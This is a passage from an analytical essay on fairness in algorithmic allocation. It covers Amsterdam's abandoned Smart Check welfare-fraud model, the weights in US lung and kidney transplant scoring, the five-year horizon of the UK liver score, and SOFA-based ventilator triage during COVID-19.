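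The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, which had cost roughly half a million euros.

### Which problems came from a conflict of values

The pilot failed by the city's own criterion. The impossibility results apply only to meeting several fairness criteria at once, so a conflict between definitions of fairness cannot explain why the model wrongly flagged more women than men, or more Dutch than non-Dutch applicants.

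The threshold was probably one of the problems. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The error rates in the table imply that the original model caught 44% of the Dutch applicants who needed investigating. If those rates held and 7% of Dutch applicants really needed investigating, the model would correctly flag about 31 out of every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 240. Nearly nine in ten flags would be mistakes, compared with four in ten in the table. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

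Chance may account for some of the reversal. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in thirteen even if the model treated men and women alike. That would fit the city's finding that its bias analysis was inconclusive.

The labels were a more serious weakness, because reweighting can balance a model's results across groups without correcting the judgments the model learned from. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a similar problem in hiring. Sariola and colleagues resampled data to equalize base rates, and the result looked fair on the usual measures. But a comparison with data from audit studies, which test employers directly, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

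Other problems involved a choice between values. Reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive shares, but the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. This is what one would expect if the new weights lowered the scores of non-Dutch applicants. The model would then flag only the stronger cases among them, so its flags on non-Dutch applicants, which were already more reliable than those on Dutch applicants, would become even more reliable. The city had decided that the gap in false discovery rates mattered less than the burden of needless investigations, and better data would not have shown whether that decision was right.

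The city also had to choose which groups to compare. The original model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting by nationality widened the gap. The city didn't notice, because its bias analysis didn't include whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall but still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves a related result about fairness measures, that no finite checklist of them can certify a model as fair.

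### Whether reducing one gap always widens another

Lighthouse Reports compares the conflict between fairness definitions to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. That happened in Amsterdam, but the mathematics doesn't require it. The impossibility results mean only that certain gaps cannot all be zero, but they can still all shrink.

Suppose a better model flagged 400 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 140 of them wrongly, and 480 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 150 of them wrongly. If the base rates stayed at 47% and 60%, the gap between the groups would narrow on every measure.

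| Gap between the groups | Original model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 points | 8 points |
| False discovery rate | 6 points | 4 points |
| False positive share | 4 points | 1 point |
| False positive rate | 18 points | 11 points |

The improvement comes mainly from identifying more of the Dutch applications that need investigating (260 per 1,000 instead of 209) with almost the same number of mistakes. Amsterdam's data may not have been good enough to achieve this, in which case the obstacle would have been the data rather than the theorem.

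Experiments also suggest that the trade-off is common but not universal. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) found in tests on four datasets that improving one fairness measure often worsened another. In a few cases, including the COMPAS data, giving one measure almost all the weight made both worse, so reducing that weight would have improved both. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) found many possible models with nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values, even when base rates differed moderately. Such models were often easier to find when few people were selected, which would have suited a city that wanted fewer investigations.

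Officials who believe that every gain in fairness brings an equal loss elsewhere have little reason to look for better features or more reliable labels.

### The people who rejected the question

Some of the people Smart Check would have scored opposed any version of it. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. In March 2022 it told the city to stop. One member, Anke van der Vliet, recalled that "everyone was against it."

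Goelzer lists three objections from the council. It thought it was discriminatory to treat age, among other variables, as a sign of possible fraud. It thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate, given that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. And it objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The city continued the project after removing age and some other variables, which partly met the first objection.

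No choice of fairness measure could have answered the other two. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, suggests imagining that COMPAS had shown no racial disparity and asking whether using it would then have been just. If Smart Check had wrongly flagged the same share of every group, the council could still have called it a disproportionate intrusion. An analyst who showed the council all four measures and asked it to pick one would have been open about the ambiguity in "fair" but would have missed what the council most wanted to discuss.

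Narayanan argues that such questions belong to democratic politics, and that the technologists who build a public system lack the authority to set its goals. Amsterdam's elected city council had little chance to set those goals. Council member Elisabeth IJmker learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of development, and felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide. IJmker thought that questions such as "What is bias?" were political, and that the city's many protocols had obscured them.

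De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have accepted the model, saying there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. But the council's argument about proportionality did not depend on emotion, and people outside the system may misjudge how those inside it feel. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and UK about using AI to decide benefit claims. Benefit recipients were more sceptical than other people, who overestimated recipients' trust in AI even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The surveys asked about trading more wrongful rejections for faster decisions, not about fraud checks, so they are only indirect evidence about Amsterdam.

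After rejecting Smart Check, the city still had to choose whom to investigate. It went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back was also a decision. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always said so, but she wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and its own distrust of people on benefits. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people entitled to benefits who had never applied.

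## Organ allocation and the numbers that rank patients

A city can decide not to score the people who ask it for help, as Amsterdam did, but a transplant service has to rank its patients somehow. It never has enough organs, and when a donor dies, staff have only hours to find a recipient for each organ.

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the ranking rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. The network must follow the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 and a regulation known as the Final Rule. The Thoracic Organ Transplantation Committee's *Proposal to Require Updates of Certain Clinical Factors Every 14 Days* quotes the relevant part of the regulation, which requires policies to avoid wasting organs, avoid futile transplants, and promote both patients' access to transplants and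 "the efficient management of organ placement".

Transplant specialists usually sort such aims under two principles. Utility means getting the most good out of the available organs, and equity means giving patients a fair chance of receiving one. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) notes that the Act and the OPTN's ethical guidance call for a balance between the two but don't require it to be 50/50. They don't set any other ratio either, so whoever writes the ranking has to choose one.

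### Ranking by years of life

In the 2000s, the OPTN's kidney committee proposed ranking candidates largely by utility, measured as how much longer each would live with a new kidney than on dialysis. *Calculating Life Years from Transplant* (Wolfe et al., 2008) describes how to estimate that difference.

Because a 30-year-old usually has more years to gain than a 65-year-old, opponents objected that the ranking discriminated against older people and might breach the Age Discrimination Act of 1975. The OPTN's compromise took effect in December 2014. The 20% of kidneys expected to last longest go mostly to the 20% of adult candidates expected to live longest after a transplant. Waiting time counts for much more in allocating the rest.

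The compromise gave each principle a share of the kidneys, so people could now argue about the size of the shares. Two participants in Larkin's exercise wanted the top group to be larger than 20%, and one of them complained that the survival estimate excluded some diabetics in their thirties.

### From categories to a composite score

The 2014 rules sort candidates into classes, and someone just outside a class can rank far below someone just inside it. The OPTN planned to replace such rules, organ by organ, with what it calls continuous distribution. Each candidate gets a rating between 0 and 1 on each of several attributes. The computer multiplies each rating by the attribute's weight and adds up the results:

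score = (weight 1 × rating 1) + (weight 2 × rating 2) + …

Lungs came first, in March 2023. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights, which add up to 100.

| Attribute | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Expected survival over the next year without a transplant (the shorter, the more points) | 25 |
| Expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 |
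| Biology that makes a match hard to find: blood type, antibodies and height (5 each) | 15 |
| Access: under 18 (20), previously donated an organ (5) | 25 |
| Placement efficiency: distance between the donor's hospital and the candidate's | 10 |

The weights are easy to read and argue about, but the rating scales, the curves that turn medical facts into ratings, can matter just as much. Some candidates have antibodies that rule out many donors. On the OPTN's curve, a candidate who is incompatible with 90% of donors gets 3.1 of the 5 antibody points, but one who is incompatible with 50% gets only 0.45. Similarly, on the urgency curve, a candidate who is expected to live for only half of the coming year without a transplant gets 4.2 of the 25 points, whereas a straight line would give 12.5. Whoever drew these curves decided that severe disadvantage should count for far more than moderate disadvantage,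 and someone who knew only the weights would miss that.

### Asking 431 people to weigh kidney patients

To help set the weights for kidney allocation, the OPTN asked people involved in transplantation to compare eight attributes, two at a time. Larkin reports that 431 people took part between January and March 2022. Each of the 28 comparisons described two patients, such as one who could no longer get dialysis and another who was a short drive from the donor's hospital. Participants chose which patient should have priority and how strongly, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important).

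The method, called the Analytic Hierarchy Process, treats these answers as ratios. Suppose someone gives urgency a 3 over survival, survival a 3 over proximity, and urgency a 9 over proximity. These answers are consistent, because 3 × 3 = 9. The weights for urgency, survival and proximity are then in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1, or 69%, 23% and 8%.

Most people's answers aren't this consistent. If the last answer had been 5 instead of 9, the method would use the weights that come closest to matching all three answers. With three attributes, it can calculate each weight by multiplying together that attribute's scores against all three attributes, including a score of 1 against itself, and taking the cube root of the product. Urgency gets the cube root of 1 × 3 × 5, survival of ⅓ × 1 × 3, and proximity of ⅕ × ⅓ × 1. Rescaled to total 100%, the weights are 64%, 26% and 10%.

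Combining different people's answers is more troublesome. If one participant gives children a 9 over people who once donated an organ, and another gives the donors a 9 over children, the usual average is 1, which means the two groups matter equally, though neither participant believes that. Participants did split over this pair. Larkin also attributes many of the moderate preferences and ties to varied answers within every group. A weight in the middle may therefore reflect either a shared moderate view or a disagreement between people with strong views.

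Participants as a whole ranked medical urgency first and placement efficiency last, but the weights differed between groups, so the overall ratings depended on who took part. Transplant hospital professionals made up 65% of participants and patients 10%, and Larkin warns that the overall ratings lean towards the professionals' preferences. The report therefore gives a second set of ratings, in which six groups count equally. One of the six, the general public and others, made up 1% of participants. In the second set, this group of about four people counts for as much as about 280 hospital professionals. Neither set shows what the public thinks, and Larkin tells the committee not to treat the exercise as an opinion survey.

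The wording of the questions also affected what the weights meant. Four days after the exercise opened, the organisers changed the description of the nearby patient. They told participants to assume that the other patient was very far away and the organ would need a very long flight. Anyone who had already answered might have pictured two hospitals in neighbouring states.

The participants' comments are more informative than their ratings. Several people wanted former living donors near the top of the list, for at least three reasons. Some thought that priority would encourage others to donate. One thought donors had earned it. A donor wrote that the system had promised it, and that lowering it now would be bad faith. These participants agreed on an outcome but not on the reasons for it, which is a kind of agreement Sunstein describes, and their agreement weakens once the cases change. One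 participant suggested that people who had given a kidney should get more priority for a kidney than people who had given another organ. That makes sense if priority is meant to compensate donors for lost kidney function, but less sense if it is meant to encourage every kind of donation.

Other participants objected to the form of the question. They wrote that the right answer depended on the kidney, because a poor-quality kidney deteriorates on a long journey and should go to a nearby patient, while a good one can be sent farther to reach a child. A simple weighted sum can't express this, since it gives proximity the same weight for every kidney. The committee later considered "donor modifiers", which change the weights according to the organ's quality.

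The exercise gave the committee only a starting point for the weights. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) reports that the committee then wrote down the results it wanted for each of ten attributes, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched for weights that would produce them. For example, the committee wanted patients with many antibodies to get transplants at the same rate as others, and kidneys to travel no further than necessary. Asking people about results is probably more sensible than asking them about weights, because few can tell what a weight of 12% would do to anyone. But the goals can still conflict, since patients with rare matches often need kidneys from far away. Several of the goals also just keep a group's priority similar to current policy, much as the US Sentencing Commission fell back on past practice.

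In September 2023, the OPTN's Board of Directors expanded the project to include reducing the number of kidneys that go unused and the number that go to patients out of order. The committee was still working on these aims in early 2025. The project was then paused, which left kidney candidates under the older system of classes. In November, the Board was discussing what a decision about lungs would mean for "unpausing" the scores for other organs (OPTN, 2025).

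### Five points for placement efficiency

The lung score seemed to work well in most respects. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, reports that early studies found more transplants and fewer waiting-list deaths, with no loss in short-term survival after transplants. Patients with blood type O and those with many antibodies still fared worse than others. Lungs also travelled further, and more of them went to patients out of ranked order.

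Local organisations place an organ out of order when they skip people on the ranked list. In October 2025, HRSA reported that this had become more common after the lung score was introduced. About 15% of lungs were placed out of order in 2024. The Board asked its lung committee for a change that would make the list easier to follow.

The committee could not simulate whether a new score would make people follow the rules. An attendee at its 13 November meeting explained that human behaviour was too unpredictable to model (OPTN, 2025). The committee relied on indirect measures instead. In October it had considered several, including the number of hospitals contacted and the distance travelled (OPTN, 2025). By 17 November, it had simulations of three new distance scales (OPTN, 2025).

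| | Efficiency weight | Hospitals among the first 25 offers (median, previously 16) | Simulated deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale 1 | 18 | 14 | Stable |
| Scale 2 | 15 | 14 | Slight rise, within the margin of error |
| Scale 3 | 10 | 15 | Beginning to rise |

All three shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles, but they also slightly reduced transplants for children, and possibly for the shortest candidates. Scale 2 was the least harmful to children.

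In the first of two votes, all 12 committee members who voted wanted no change until they had monitored the trend for longer. The vice chair then asked which scale they would choose if the Board insisted on acting. Nine chose scale 2 with a weight of 15, and three abstained. On 20 November, the Board adopted that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2. Critics have since cited the first vote as unanimous opposition. The Board's summary reports the committee's discomfort but lists the fallback choice under the heading "Committee Recommendation".

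### What the change does to two patients

The Board raised the weight of placement efficiency from 10 to 15 points and reduced the other weights proportionally to make up the difference. Survival on the waiting list, survival after a transplant, and access each fell from 25 to 23.61, and biology fell from 15 to 14.17.

Suppose two candidates differ only in biology and distance. Patient A is hard to match and far away, with ratings of 0.8 for biology and 0.2 for efficiency. Patient B is easy to match and nearby, with ratings of 0.1 and 0.9.

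| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 14.0 | 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.5 |
| New weights | 0.8 × 14.17 + 0.2 × 15 = 14.3 | 0.1 × 14.17 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.9 |

The lungs now go to B instead of A, though nothing about either patient has changed. A leads by 0.7 on biology and B by 0.7 on efficiency, so the order depends only on which attribute has the larger weight, and that has just changed from biology to efficiency.

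This example keeps the ratings fixed, but the Board also changed the distance scale, which mattered more than the five-point increase in weight. Under the OPTN's old formula, a candidate 400 nautical miles from the donor got 8.43 points and one 1,000 miles away got 7.18, a difference of 1.25. Raising the weight to 15 without changing the scale would have increased the difference to about 1.9. With both changes, the two candidates get 12.75 and 3.75 points, a difference of 9.

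Patients of any blood type can accept lungs from a type O donor, but type O patients can accept no others. Two otherwise similar candidates might be waiting for a pair of type O lungs, a type O candidate 1,000 miles away and a type A candidate, who can accept lungs from more donors, 400 miles away. Counting only blood type and distance, the type O candidate used to lead by 12.2 points to 8.7. Now the type A candidate leads by 13.0 to 8.5. People who heard that the Board had moved five points out of 100 would probably not have expected a change of that size.

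### The case for the change and the case against it

HRSA and the Board argued that a ranking protects patients only if people follow it. When a local organisation skips down the list, the patients it passes over lose the place their score gave them, and no public rule determines who gains. An HRSA representative told the committee that the practice had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list across all organs, and one organ in five the year before. Compliance had fallen in the Northeast and Midwest, where the 2023 score had changed allocation most, but not in the West, where it had changed little. This pattern suggests that the score contributed to the problem. A list that begins with patients at many distant hospitals takes longer to work through, which gives staff a reason to skip some of them.

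The Board had also hoped to improve access for type O patients, but it thought skipping might keep any such reform from working, so it wanted to deal with compliance first. HRSA thought the law was at stake and warned that lawsuits were diverting money from patients. Its representatives thought the predicted rise in deaths was small and partly speculative, and told the committee that the OPTN could watch the results and change course within about two months.

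Committee members replied that the problem was already shrinking. HRSA's own data showed out-of-sequence lung placements falling almost to their level before the 2023 score, without any change in policy. Board members worried that the improvement might last only as long as people knew they were being watched. The worry was reasonable, but waiting three to six months, as committee members suggested, would have helped to test it.

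Some members also doubted that distance was the main cause of delay. One pointed out that hospitals have an hour to answer the first notification, then half an hour for each patient, so working through 20 patients could take 11 hours no matter how close together the hospitals were. The committee had spent more than a year preparing other ways to speed up offers, which the Board had approved but the OPTN had not yet put into effect. Another member suggested simply enforcing the existing rules.

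The committee also worried about which patients the change would hurt. Shorter candidates already get fewer transplants, and many of them are women. A representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the national data, warned that such disadvantages multiply when a short patient also has type O blood. The representative thought the change might increase skipping if hospitals tried to make up for their patients' lost access. The most urgent patients tend to receive lungs from further away, so points for proximity may also count against them. Because few patients die on the list in any one period, the registry's staff doubted that a short trial would detect the harm.

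Better data could settle much of this by showing whether long lists cause skipping, whether the decline would have lasted, and how many patients would die waiting. But the two sides also had different priorities. The committee's chair said that it would not endorse any policy that raised deaths on the waiting list. HRSA saw compliance with the law as the purpose of the change, and suggested offsetting any effect on deaths by adjusting other parts of the score. One attendee estimated that a large increase in the efficiency weight would add only two deaths for every 100 years that patients spent on the list. Even if everyone had accepted that figure and been certain that the change would stop people skipping the list, the committee could still have found the added deaths unacceptable while HRSA accepted them.

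The Final Rule doesn't settle this question, because it lists access and efficient placement without ranking them. The precise score of 2023 hadn't settled it either. Everyone could see that efficiency counted for 10 points, but people could accept that figure as a reasonable start without agreeing on what would justify changing it.

### After the vote

The change took effect on 7 May 2026, and HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* told hospitals to update their materials. The public had its first formal chance to comment after that, from 20 May to 3 July (OPTN, 2026).

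Patient groups had already objected. In a February letter backed by 17 organisations, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) asked why the Board had overridden its experts and whether it would consult the public at all. In *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), the Foundation accused the OPTN of endangering lives with a "fix it later" approach. The Foundation also reported that the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, a professional body, had argued that the OPTN had not proved that the problem existed or that the remedy was effective.

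Many of the comments followed a template that the Foundation provided, and nearly 350 people had used its website to submit a comment before the deadline. The opposition was well organised, but this is weak evidence of what patients in general think. Some of the claims were also too strong. The template said the five points came from categories about a patient's medical condition, but about 1.4 of them came from the points for children and former donors. One lung recipient wrote that the OPTN had concluded that the change would not address skipping. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, in the version published for comment, said only that the change would not "completely alleviate" it.

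Other comments raised points the simulations had not covered. The Hermansky-Pudlak Syndrome Network represents people with a rare disease that scars the lungs and causes severe bleeding. These patients often need transfusions, which can leave them with antibodies against most donors. They then lose points because of treatment that kept them alive. The director of a laboratory that matches donors with patients had seen no modelling of patients with many antibodies. LifeLink of Florida, which recovers organs and offers them to hospitals, took no position on the weights but asked the Board to explain why it had departed from its committee's advice, according to OPTN's record of the comments. LifeLink's executive director, Darren Lahrman, signed the comment and sits on the Board.

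Judging whether the change works will be difficult. The OPTN plans to compare several periods, including August 2025 to May 2026, which it calls the "increased AOOS awareness era" (AOOS stands for allocation out of sequence). This should help separate the effect of the new score from the effect of scrutiny. But when a Board member asked in June for public figures on skipping for each organ, HRSA replied that it was still building them (OPTN, 2026).

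When comments closed in July, the Board had not yet decided whether to make the change permanent. Under its resolution, the change would expire in May 2027, 12 months after taking effect, unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it. The Board has also been working on the skipping itself. Its August agenda (OPTN, 2026) included a separate policy on out-of-sequence offers, which the Board planned to put out for comment in September.

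### The five-year horizon in the UK liver score

Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the UK's transplant system, has offered many livers to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. The score estimates how much longer a patient would live with the liver on offer than without it. It seems to follow a single norm, which is to give each liver to the person who would benefit most, and the British dispute over livers was not about how to weigh competing aims.

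But the calculation covers only the next five years, so no patient's calculated gain can exceed five years, however long they might live with a new liver.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Next 5 years: expected years alive without a transplant | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Next 5 years: expected years alive with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Benefit over 5 years** | **1** | **2** |
| Next 25 years: expected years alive without a transplant | 6 | 3 |
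| Next 25 years: expected years alive with a transplant | 20 | 11 |
| **Benefit over 25 years** | **14** | **8** |

Younger patients often survive somewhat longer without a transplant, which lowers their score, and most of their benefit from one would come after the five-year horizon. Attia and colleagues modelled the score in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024) and found that it favoured older patients. The *Financial Times* had brought the problem to wide attention in 2023, more than five years after the score came into use. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (2024), Narayanan, Wang, Kapoor and Barocas treat the horizon as an example of a seemingly minor technical decision with life-or-death effects.

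Critics of the American kidney proposal had made the opposite complaint, that counting the years gained over a whole lifetime was unfair to the old. The British score, which critics call unfair to the young, counts the years gained over five years. Both measure how much life a transplant adds, so someone who supported "the greatest benefit" in general terms could have endorsed either without noticing the difference.

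NHS Blood and Transplant has defended the score by pointing to fewer deaths among people waiting for a liver. Saving more lives could justify keeping the score despite its flaws. But a fall in total deaths doesn't show that the remaining risk is fairly divided between age groups, or that a longer horizon would have saved fewer people.

Another reason to use a short horizon is that predictions for the next 20 years are less reliable than predictions for the next five, because they rely on data from patients who had their transplants long ago, when treatment was different. But leaving the later years out of the score counts them as worth nothing. A designer could instead use a rough estimate of those years, or give younger patients extra points, as the US lung score does for children. Either remedy would require someone to decide openly how much a young patient's later years should count against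 an older patient's more immediate need.

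## Ventilator triage and the meaning of saving the most lives

In early 2020 hospitals expected to run out of ventilators. Like the designers of the British liver score, they had to decide how far ahead to look when comparing patients, but they had much less time. American states relied on crisis standards of care, the rules a health system follows when a disaster leaves it unable to treat everyone as usual. According to *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021), all such standards in the United States abandoned first come, first served and gave scarce intensive care to the patients most likely to survive. Hardly anyone objects to saving the most lives, but the people who wrote the protocols had to decide what counted as saving a life.

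### Three patients and one ventilator

Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and three patients who will die without it. Walter has heart disease, Nadia was healthy until she caught the virus, and Tom has a serious chronic illness.

| | Walter, 72 | Nadia, 45 | Tom, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving hospital alive | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Chance of being alive in five years | 40% | 55% | 35% |
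| Average years of life after leaving hospital | 6 | 35 | 12 |
| Expected years gained (first row × third row) | 4.8 | 21 | 6 |

A doctor who counts patients discharged alive ranks Walter first, Nadia second and Tom third. If the doctor counts people alive in five years, the order is Nadia, Walter, Tom. If the doctor counts years of life, it is Nadia, Tom, Walter. If the doctor gives priority to those who have lived least, it is Tom, Nadia, Walter.

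The first two are plainly readings of "save the most lives". The wording seems to fit the first better, but a patient who goes home and dies a week later hardly counts as saved, so the purpose of the norm is a reason to look at longer survival. Counting life-years, as the American kidney committee once proposed, measures how much life a hospital saves rather than how many lives. Priority for those who have lived least is a separate norm about fairness, though it is easy to confuse with counting life-years because both usually favour the young.

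The philosopher Julian Savulescu (2025) separates the two in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* by imagining a choice between a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old who would each live another 20 years if saved. Someone counting life-years would be indifferent. So would the bioethicist John Harris, who thinks everyone has an equal claim until they have had a "fair innings" of about 70 years. But in surveys by Savulescu and colleagues, most people wanted to save the 35-year-old.

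### The SOFA score

To estimate who would survive, most states used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, which the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine created in 1994 to measure how badly a patient's organs are failing. Doctors give 0 to 4 points for each of six measurements: oxygen in the blood, blood pressure, creatinine (for the kidneys), bilirubin (for the liver), platelets and a coma scale. The total runs from 0 to 24, with higher scores for sicker patients. *What Should Be Roles of Federal Clinician Governors in Motivating Equity* (Mikell, Savage Hoggard and Schmidt, 2023) summarises the state plans and shows that some states used SOFA alone to sort patients into priority groups, while others also favoured groups such as essential workers, children or pregnant people.

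Miller and colleagues compared three systems that many hospitals and states imitated.

| Priority | Pennsylvania | New York | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Second | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 |
| Third | 9–11 | 12 or more | 12–14 |
| Fourth | 12 or more | – | 15 or more |

A patient with a score of 8 belonged to the first group in Maryland's system but the second in the other two. Another difference had more to do with the meaning of the norm. The designers in Pennsylvania and Maryland also wanted to count long-term survival, so they moved some patients down for serious chronic illness, while the New York system did not. Walter might therefore have lost his place because of his heart disease in Pennsylvania but not in New York, although both systems were supposed to save the most lives.

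### How well the score predicts death

SOFA was a poor predictor of who would die. In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) studied 7,660 adults who needed life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals between March 2020 and March 2022. They selected the records so that 90% of admissions were positive for COVID-19, as in a severe surge. None of the hospitals ran out of ventilators, so the records show how patients fared with treatment. They built their models on data from 12 hospitals around Chicago and tested them on data from 10 around St Louis.

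Their main measure, the AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A coin toss would score 0.5. At the St Louis hospitals, SOFA scored 0.54 and New York's three groups scored 0.51. Adding age raised the figure to 0.62, which is still modest. (The paper's abstract gives 0.66, the figure for the Chicago hospitals.)

SOFA alone overestimated deaths among younger patients and underestimated them among older ones. It implied that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but only 5% did. For patients over 80 it implied 14%, but 31% died. The combined score adds about 0.26 points for each year of age above 18. A 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 10 then gets about 13 points and an 80-year-old with a SOFA score of 4 gets about 20, so the 30-year-old goes first, although the 80-year-old would go first on SOFA alone.

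Many states had removed age from their protocols, following guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. People might include age because they think the young have a stronger claim to be saved, or because they want to predict who will leave hospital alive. Hermsen and colleagues argue for using it for prediction. A state that bans age altogether rules out both uses, and on their evidence it would probably save fewer people.

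### Errors that differ by race

Miller and colleagues tested whether a SOFA score predicts the same risk of death for Black and white patients, the same question Northpointe asked about COMPAS. They used records of 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black patients had 2% lower odds of dying than white patients with equivalent scores. In Pennsylvania's first group, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of white patients.

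Black patients in the study were also almost eight years younger on average, but a small difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis. Creatinine may partly explain this, because it tends to be higher in Black people than in white people with the same kidney function. A Black patient can therefore get extra points, and lower priority, without being more likely to die.

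The scores were distributed almost identically in that study, but not among patients with COVID-19. In *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, which covers 2,320 patients in the Yale New Haven system, Black patients had greater odds than white patients of scoring 6 or more, which would exclude them from Pennsylvania's first group. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also reports higher scores for Black patients, with no significant difference in deaths. A study of 166,751 patients from before the pandemic, cited in *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems*, found that SOFA and two other scores overpredicted deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

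The evidence is mixed. Mikell and colleagues cite a study by Gershengorn and others that found SOFA similarly accurate across racial and ethnic groups. That finding may be compatible with the error at the St Louis hospitals, since a score can rank patients equally well within each group and still overstate the risk for one of them. SOFA predicted that 13.6% of Black patients at those hospitals would die, but 12.0% did. Adding age to the score lowered the prediction only to 13.4%.

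A better measure would be both fairer and more accurate, as in Fazelpour's example of the health care tool, and here it would also save more lives. Mikell and colleagues list proposals such as dropping creatinine or replacing it with another kidney test.

Whether to count chronic illness is a harder question. Colorado's protocol counted it and predicted 28-day survival slightly better than New York's. But poverty and discrimination make many chronic illnesses more common among disadvantaged people, so allocating ventilators by even perfectly accurate predictions could give these people fewer of them. The hospital would then have to choose between saving more people and refusing to add to an earlier injustice.

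### Exclusions, ties and lotteries

Disability-rights groups began complaining to the Office for Civil Rights in March 2020. One complaint concerned an old Alabama plan that described people with severe intellectual disabilities as possibly poor candidates for ventilators, and the state withdrew the plan that April. In August, Utah settled a complaint by agreeing, among other things, to stop using long-term life expectancy in triage, which in effect moved the state from one reading of "save the most lives" to another.

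A rule that excludes a whole category of patients is quick to apply and leaves an exhausted doctor little to decide, but it ignores differences within the category. A fit 81-year-old may have better prospects than many people of 65, but an age limit of 80 would exclude her without an examination. According to Savulescu, doctors in Italy proposed age limits and met a hostile response. British doctors avoided age and used "frailty" instead, which Savulescu regards as a stand-in for chance of survival, length of survival and quality of life. If so, the change of word let them combine all three without saying how much each counted.

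Protocols without exclusions still need a way to break ties, and the tie-breaker could easily have mattered more than the score. In Hermsen and colleagues' data, about 76% of life-support episodes began with a score of 7 or less, which put the patient in New York's first group. If 100 patients with the same mix of scores needed ventilators and only 50 were available, the score would rule out about 24 patients. The tie-breaker would determine which 50 of the other 76 received one.

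One possible tie-breaker is to give priority to patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, using the Social Vulnerability Index, which ranks neighbourhoods on 15 social factors. The National Academies proposed using the index this way for vaccines. It could offset some of the harm from biased scores, but because it describes where patients live, it could favour a rich person in a poor district. Another idea is a reserve system, which sets aside some ventilators for a group, such as people with chronic conditions, who compete only with each other for those ventilators.

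A lottery gives everyone the same chance and needs no prediction. Bhavani and colleagues simulated several ways of allocating ventilators to patients with COVID-19, and Mikell and colleagues summarize the results. The lottery saved the fewest lives, but survival did not differ between racial and ethnic groups. Under SOFA alone, Black patients survived at a significantly lower rate than average. Giving ventilators to the youngest first saved more people than any other method, and more Black patients than the lottery did. So a rule that seems to favor those who have lived least saved more lives than SOFA, the score that states had adopted to save the most lives. The result depends on how strongly age predicts death from COVID-19, and might not hold for a disease that mainly kills the young.

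First come, first served favors people who live near a hospital or whose relatives recognize the symptoms early, because they tend to arrive first. The rule therefore isn't random, though it looks like a natural lottery. Savulescu suspects that doctors find it comfortable because they seem not to be making a decision.

In *Can Bioethics Guide Governance in Public Health Emergencies?*, Conley and Davis (2022) conclude that hospitals rarely, if ever, used the recommended rationing strategies. They cite news reports that every American COVID-19 patient who needed a ventilator in the first surge got one. They also report that the public reacted very badly on learning that bioethicists had designed scores for rationing care. They share the public's distaste, and argue that elected officials should make such decisions and consult experts only for basic medical information.

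### Germany's triage law

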